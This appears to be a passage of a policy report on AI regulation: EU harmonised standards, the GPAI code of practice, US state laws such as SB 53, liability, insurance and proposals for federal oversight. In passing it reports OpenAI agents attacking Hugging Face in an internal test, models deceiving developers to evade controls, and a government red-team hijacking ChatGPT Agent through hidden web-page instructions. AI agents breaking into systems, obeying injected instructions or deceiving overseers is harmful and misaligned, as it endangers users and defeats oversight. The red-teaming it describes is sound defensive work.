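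Certified procedures may still improve behaviour. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American facilities certified to ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, reduced their toxic emissions faster than comparable uncertified facilities. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had shown no such benefit, perhaps because, unlike ISO 14001, it did not yet require an outside audit. But emissions are much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so managers and auditors could more easily tell whether a procedure was working.

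### Harmonised standards in Europe

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required a new standard for quality management even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. The Commission judged the ISO standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A danger to bystanders that would cost a company little could therefore rank low under the ISO definition but high under the Act's.

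The Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC draft it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume it has met the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show by other means that it complies. European standards bodies can also write standards on their own initiative, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that these do not necessarily become harmonised standards.

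The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. EN 18286, on quality management, was finished first. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that companies using the standard are presumed to meet the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the Act.

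EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, governs how a company organises its work. A provider presumed to have a proper quality system must still prove that its hiring tool is accurate enough, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates considerably when it says the standard "changes everything". These standards cover high-risk systems, while separate duties apply to the general-purpose models that frontier developers build.

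### How the standards ran late

The Commission made its first request in May 2023. According to a presentation to the Council of the EU, the deadline was April 2025. The Act appeared only in July 2024, so the experts spent more than a year working on standards for a law whose wording could still change. The presentation attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the need for consensus and the many experts new to standards work. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. By April, Euronews (2025) was reporting that the work would extend into 2026.

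In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC set a target of the last quarter of 2026 and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes another shortcut, publishing a standard after a successful enquiry without a final formal vote. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that some committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

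The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its preamble lists the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities among the reasons. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the regulation did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

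Postponement spares companies from guessing what compliance means. But it also lets a company that dislikes a legal duty benefit if its experts help write the standard and work slowly. There is no evidence that anyone did this on purpose, and the causes above are enough to explain the delay. The Commission had proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and no later than the new dates. The adopted regulation uses fixed dates, so companies have less to gain from further delay.

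The Commission could also write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so yet but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* recommends using them only in exceptional cases, with better safeguards for transparency and participation. The threat of using them could also be useful, since a committee that failed to agree would lose control of the text.

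### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the EU has a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. Independent experts led the drafting, took comments from nearly a thousand participants, and finished in July 2025 after less than ten months. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but gets no presumption of conformity.

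The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is meant only for the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that follows it must do the following.

1. Write a safety framework and submit it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. Examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
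3. Test its models, normally with some help from independent evaluators.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable by criteria it has set in advance, and hold back or add safeguards if they are not.
5. Protect its models from theft and report serious incidents.

The company still sets its own criteria, as it did under the promises made in Seoul. But a public authority now reads its reasoning and, since August 2026, has had the power to enforce the underlying law.

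More than twenty companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, though it signed the unenforceable White House Accord a year later. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance another way.

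A quickly written text can leave much to interpret. More than a year after the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how companies should read one of the code's ten safety commitments. That commitment requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The analysis adds a detailed checklist, which a standards committee might have written at the start.

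### Agreeing how to measure

Neither the code nor ISO/IEC 42001 settles how to measure whether a model is dangerous. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that has long maintained the country's units and measurement methods, is responsible for much of this work. It publishes voluntary guidance and has no power to penalise an AI company. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework gave organisations a common vocabulary for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk.

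NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models, has moved on to narrower problems. In January 2026 it published a draft guide on how to choose and run automated benchmarks and report the results. Results can depend heavily on the test settings, as OpenAI found when it measured attempted break-ins with and without the public version's instructions and software. A figure from either test would mislead readers who didn't know which settings were used. In February CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how to make them secure and able to work together.

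A NIST report from February 2026 distinguishes a model's score on the questions in a test from its expected score on the larger set of questions they represent. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of exactly 80 per cent. If those questions are a random sample of a much larger set, its score on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 86 per cent. A developer that reports the score without the range can make a small lead over a rival look more certain than it is.

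MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics, supplies tests. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of harm, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons keeps about half the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. A system's grade depends mainly on how it compares with a reference built from existing models. If the reference gives harmful answers to 4 per cent of the prompts, a system that does so for between 2 and 6 per cent is graded "Good", and one that does so for less than 2 per cent is graded "Very Good". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, which requires harmful answers to less than 0.1 per cent of the prompts.

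A "Good" system is therefore about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough. In October 2025 MLCommons released an early test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Text models scored about 20 percentage points lower on safety under attack than on ordinary prompts, so even an accurate grade for ordinary use can give a buyer little information about how a model would withstand a determined attacker. Several large AI companies are members of MLCommons, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the companies whose products it grades, though a published method makes any favouritism easier to detect.

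### Speed, influence and access

Standards are slow to produce. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the first request to its citation, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. A definition of an incident, or a rule about what a test report must contain, can remain useful for a decade, but a list of dangerous capabilities may be out of date within months. Committees can put the durable parts in the standard and have it refer to a separate list that a smaller group updates often, as long as someone outside the companies supervises that group.

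Large companies may also dominate the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that this had happened in Europe. The Commission replied that, according to a survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts on JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI. But an independent consultant may work for a technology company, and the group has demanded that consultants disclose their clients. The committee's register lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

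Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes how the consumer group ANEC contributed from the beginning. Small firms, academics and civil society are less well represented at ISO. When Corporate Europe Observatory raised this, the European Commission (2025) answered that its request to the European bodies already contained provisions on how they use international standards.

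The Commission opposes applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude AI companies and their staff's expertise. That is a good argument against banning company employees, but it does not justify keeping their affiliations secret. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

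Transparency matters more because committees decide more than technical questions. In the letter that opened the inquiry, the European Ombudsman wrote that the standards bodies would also have to make "broader discretionary choices". Suppose a draft allows a hiring tool to reject 5 per cent of qualified younger applicants and 7 per cent of qualified older ones. A statistician can measure the gap, but whether it is acceptable is a question of fairness. The Commission checks that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices, so whoever writes it has to make those choices.

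The best remedy is for the legislature, or a regulator answerable to it, to decide how much harm is acceptable and for the committee to decide how to measure it. Europe already has some checks. Anyone can comment on a draft at the enquiry stage, the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object afterwards. These checks work best when a draft states its value judgements explicitly, because few members of Parliament will search a quality management document for them.

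Most people also have to pay to read a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 costs around 200 Swiss francs, which is trivial for a frontier developer but discouraging for a student or a small charity, especially when one standard refers to several others. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists EN 18286 for sale. Sales help fund the standards bodies, so free access would require another source of funding.

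EU law now favours public access to harmonised standards. In March 2024, the European Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them after two non-profits had asked for copies (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, because it considers the standard part of EU law from then on. It cited EN 18286 in October. Drafts and minutes remain confidential, so people outside the committee still cannot find out who argued for a rule.

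## What only governments can do

Outside checks and agreed standards help most when companies would be careful if they could trust their rivals. They help much less in the first of the two-company tables, where A earns 1 more by rushing, no matter what B does. Proof that B is careful does not remove that gain. A can refuse any agreement that would remove it, and only a government can change the payoffs without A's consent.

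A fine of just over 1 is enough to deter a company from rushing only if the government always catches companies that rush. If it catches one in four, the fine has to be more than 4, because company A weighs a guaranteed gain of 1 against a one-in-four chance of paying the fine. A government that can see more of what companies are doing can therefore deter them with smaller fines.

### Compelling disclosure

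Compulsory disclosure mainly addresses the problem in the fourth premise, that agreements among companies do not reliably hold by themselves. Nobody can enforce a promise without finding out whether the company kept it. Disclosure also helps with the third premise, since everyone can benefit from knowing about an incident that a company may prefer to hide.

California was the first American state to require transparency from frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

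1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year.
2. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
4. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.
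5. Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the fine applies to a company that breaks its own framework as well as to one that publishes nothing. SB 53 therefore gives legal force to promises that companies used to make only to the public. A developer can still loosen its framework, but it has to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

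The maximum fine of $1 million is small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest subject to the heaviest duties, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The California Assembly's committee analysis lists other concessions, such as removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowing the definition of some incidents, which now count only if they cause harm.

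That narrower definition matters for the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. It might still qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. So a company's lawyers could dispute whether the law required a report.

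California used laws older than SB 53 to pursue OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A suit followed in November, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53.

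New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

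| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
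| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Disclosure laws suit a government that does not yet know what else to require. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. California's SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Verification is still the weak part of this approach. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

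### Requiring tests and audits

If every developer has to pass the same test, none gains a head start by skipping it. Compulsory testing therefore directly addresses the second premise, that a careful company loses ground to its rivals.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required outside audits but postponed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. That delay would have spanned several generations of models. The final law contains neither compulsory audits nor the "kill switch" of earlier proposals, Steptoe notes. Illinois addressed audits in SB 315, which it enacted in 2026 with Anthropic's support.

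Governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI examine whether models can help people build biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems, and how hard it is to defeat the models' safeguards. The British institute also studies loss of control. Both bodies depend mostly on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that covered models before and after release.

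In one case from this work, which OpenAI described in September 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought such flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. But CAISI's testers combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, in which instructions hidden on a web page redirect the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

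OpenAI was willing to make that repair, which was cheap and protected its own customers. The case doesn't show what would happen if a government tester found a problem that would take six months to fix, but CAISI could not have ordered the company to wait.

The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives some idea of how much safeguards can improve. The institute's testers needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still got past the protections of every system they tested.

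### Secrets and public money

Some tests need knowledge that a company cannot lawfully collect. To judge whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how nuclear weapons work, and much of that is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that looks after the country's warheads, to build a filter that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. A government can share the filter without publishing the classified information behind it. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was 96 per cent accurate in early tests.

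Protection from a nuclear or biological attack is a public good, and governments can pay for it out of taxes. The British government funds part of the Alignment Project this way. Public money also lets testers examine models without the developers' invitation. In 2025 CAISI downloaded several models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared them with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

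### Stopping a model

A government can fine a developer only after a violation, which is too late if thousands of people have already downloaded the model's weights. To prevent such a release, the government needs the power to block it in advance.

The European Union comes closest to having this power. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

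1. It demands documents and information, and can fine a company that gives misleading answers.
2. If the documents are not enough, it evaluates the model itself, and can demand access to the source code and appoint independent experts.
3. It asks the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk.
4. It can require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

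A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined €1.5 billion, enough to affect its plans. But models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model in the first four months of its new powers. Its power to withdraw a model applies to what companies sell in Europe. That power would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test and one of the models was unreleased.

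Congress has not given any American agency comparable powers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September with a power to block models and a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a model under the bill, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent threat of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused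 harm on that scale.

### Making the injurer pay

Liability makes a company consider the harm it could do to strangers when it decides how careful to be. In principle, the government does not need to know which precautions are best, because the company can work that out itself.

Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion in damage, and a precaution costing $200 million would cut its probability from 2 to 1 per cent. The precaution prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A company that would have to pay for all the damage would buy it. But a company with only $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so the precaution would save it an expected $100 million, and it would not spend the $200 million. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". In this example, any company with less than $20 billion would skip the precaution.

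The incentive weakens in the same way if victims cannot trace the cause. If they could identify the responsible company in only one case in ten, even a very rich company would expect the precaution to save it only $100 million. A court could multiply the damages by ten whenever it identified the company, but the bill would then be $1 trillion, which could again exceed the company's assets. The worst disasters that people fear from AI might also leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or pay damages.

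The choice of liability rule also matters. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody has agreed what reasonable care is. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless, but it may then abandon some useful work along with the dangerous work. American legislators have mostly left these questions to the courts. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California traded away liability provisions after industry lobbying. New York's law does not let private citizens sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

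### Insurers as regulators

A government can also require companies to buy insurance. The usual argument for this is that a company may become insolvent before it has paid for all the harm it causes. If the company with $10 billion had to insure itself against the full $100 billion, and the insurer could see whether it took the precaution, taking it would lower the annual premium by about $1 billion, so the company would spend the $200 million.

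Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' influence on their customers outweighs this effect. He first looks for reasons why companies would take too little care without insurance, then asks whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct the problem. Insurers can charge risky customers more, leave them to pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or fund safety research. But in other industries, insurers have underpriced policies to win customers and accepted paperwork in place of precautions.

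Trout leaves open whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof, and does not rest his case on it. His summary of what distorts their decisions lists other causes: they race for market share, their rivals benefit from their safety research, an accident at one company damages the reputation of all, and their founders tend to be overconfident. The doubt about insolvency seems reasonable for the richest developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, so if it still held the money, it would buy the precaution in the example without any insurance. But an overconfident founder might not buy it, because he would think the probability of disaster was close to zero. An insurer would base the premium on its own estimate of that probability, and he would have to pay the premium this year.

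Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate. A specialised insurer would cover a few major developers against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the developers would own it together as a mutual, and the law would not let a company meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone. The arrangement would resemble the nuclear operators' mutual, whose premiums depend partly on inspectors' grades. He thinks a broad mandate covering many routine risks would be worse, because market forces and ordinary liability already discourage those risks more than catastrophic ones.

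The greatest difficulty is setting the premium, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. A premium that is far too low will reassure people who ought to worry. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would gain from wider use of insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

### Amodei's five principles

Most American proposals in late 2026 combine several of these powers. Amodei's essay of 30 November is the most detailed from the head of a frontier developer. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) together describe all five of his principles for a federal law.

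1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test every frontier model. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release if the risk was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
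4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
5. Developers could not go past set levels of capability until their safety and security had improved to match.

The speed limit could be a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the period.

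Making each model wait before it builds the next limits the number of generations a company can build in a year. Suppose the first model takes 180 days to build, and each model builds the next in half the time. The intervals of 180, 90, 45 days and so on add up to no more than 360 days however many models there are, so in theory progress would become unlimited within a year. If every model must wait 90 days before building the next, the intervals never fall below 90 days, and a company can build at most about four generations a year. With a wait of 60 days the limit is six, and with Anthropic's present voluntary wait of 14 days it is 26.

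The wait does not limit how much each generation improves. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, argues in Common Dreams that the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Older models could also keep doing research during the wait. The fifth principle would help with both problems, but only if somebody can define the capability levels and measure whether safety matches them.

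### Stricter and lighter proposals

On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on superhuman AI that are close to Amodei's fifth principle, but it did not specify who would enforce them.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. In Common Dreams, Sanders compares the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff, who needs to brake and not merely slow down.

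The case for a ban is strongest if nobody can tell in advance which models are dangerous. A regulator who judges models one at a time will then make mistakes, and a single mistake could be disastrous. Amodei argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. A ban would also have to specify which abilities it covers and who measures them, since models already outperform people at many intellectual tasks and fail at others.

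President Trump's administration prefers light rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". He later supported the voluntary White House Accord. The main argument for a single national standard is that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but notes that the estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions. A light national standard would override the state laws that now contain most of the binding American rules.

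A bill in the House of Representatives falls between these positions. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In November, Trahan announced changes that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to it.

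Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a presidential veto, they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the interests of the firms they are meant to govern. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that hurt start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's latest essay. He says only the leading laboratories can afford the lawyers, so they will write the rules and shut out newcomers.

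SB 53 and the RAISE Act would do little to help large companies drive out start-ups, because they reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A law that imposed the same cost on every company could have that effect. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a company with $50 million might have to close. The large company might therefore welcome the law.

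The evidence is better for a different kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them. California cut its maximum fine by 90%. Anthropic's October draft would also have given the government much less power than Amodei's November essay proposes.

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may stop a model | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
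| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, by a defined procedure |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to be stricter |

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would have let AI companies pay their evaluators directly, as the factories in Gujarat did, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that in October Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By 30 November he was harsher. He praised Amodei's essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did not do what the essay recommends, and he predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has said that he will make passing his principles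 into law one of his top priorities. Bullock sensibly proposes writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

### Knowledge, size and power

Even an honest regulator may not know enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. Governments can hire experts, as the British institute has, or license private testers. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think even scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They warn that companies could then continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

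When it is unclear whether a model is safe, it is more likely to be released if the government has to prove danger than if the developer has to prove safety. Putting the burden of proof on the developer will delay useful models as well as harmful ones. Aviation regulators put the burden on the manufacturer, but they have decades of crash data to help them judge. For AI, it would be reasonable to do the same only for the most capable models, where a mistake would do the most harm.

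A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it would miss a new company that raised billions from investors and trained a very dangerous model before it sold anything. Anthropic's proposed federal framework closes this gap by also covering developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most developers of open models would fall below such thresholds. A developer above them would face a heavier burden if it wanted to publish its weights, because it could not correct a mistake after release. This burden would hinder open research, which is a reason to set the thresholds high.

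Governments can also misuse the power to stop a model. Le Pogam objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. Yeni Şafak reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Whatever their merits, these decisions show that an American government can already put great pressure on a developer without a law defining when it may do so. A statute that listed the permitted reasons for stopping a model and included a right of appeal would restrain officials as well as companies.

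Requiring a judge's order to suspend a model, as Anthropic's draft does, makes it harder for a president to punish a company he dislikes, but also harder to stop a dangerous model quickly. One solution is to let an agency suspend a model for a few days on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Rules about AI can become outdated within a couple of years. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years. That is below the thresholds in both California and Europe, so its developer might escape the strictest duties.

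Legislators can let an agency adjust the thresholds in a law. The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new act of Parliament. An early draft of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a similar power, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

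## How the bodies can work together

No single kind of body is good at every task involved in limiting AI risk. A law can set a limit on a risk and a fine for exceeding it, but somebody also has to design a test for that risk, run it, and notice when the test no longer works.

### Four tasks

Suppose a country wants to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers when the agents have no other way to get information. A safety test for this involves four tasks.

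1. Parliament, or a regulator answerable to it, sets the goal. When a website refuses an agent's request, the agent may break in no more than once in 1,000 attempts at the task.
2. A standards body writes the test. It defines a break-in, designs imitation websites with hidden weaknesses, and fixes the agent's tools and instructions. It also requires 3,000 runs, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure.
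3. An independent evaluator runs the test on the version of the model that the company uses internally, and reports the result.
4. The regulator acts on the result. A model that fails cannot use the internet until it passes.

A company knows its own model best, but if it did all four, it would be deciding how much risk other people should bear and then assessing its own work. A non-profit could assess the work more honestly, but it was not elected to decide how many break-ins are tolerable, and it cannot cut off a model's internet access. A standards committee can agree on a definition, but it has no inspectors, and many of its members work for the companies concerned. A government has the authority to set the goal and enforce it, but it is often short of engineers. If the government also wrote and ran the test, officials who approved a dangerous model would have to expose their own mistake.

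| Missing task | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The evaluator reports four break-ins in 3,000 runs, and the company and its critics argue about whether that is acceptable |
| Writing the test | Two evaluators count break-ins differently, and the company publishes the lower figure |
| Running it independently | The public has only the company's word |
| Acting on the result | Everyone learns that the model is unsafe, and the company uses it anyway |

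In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that Western governments have neglected both the goals for AI and the tests of whether it meets them. They see a "technical deficit" in the lack of measurable requirements, and a "democratic deficit" in leaving value judgements, such as what counts as fair, to private committees.

China has been quicker to set measurable requirements. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a generative model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. But developers compile the question banks themselves, so they could presumably choose easy ones.

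### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments license private regulators and judge them by their results.

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for licences to act as private regulators, by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes. They might write rules and carry out inspections, or build software that monitors the cars directly.
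3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator, and can switch to another.
4. The government measures the outcomes among each regulator's clients. It can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if they are too poor.

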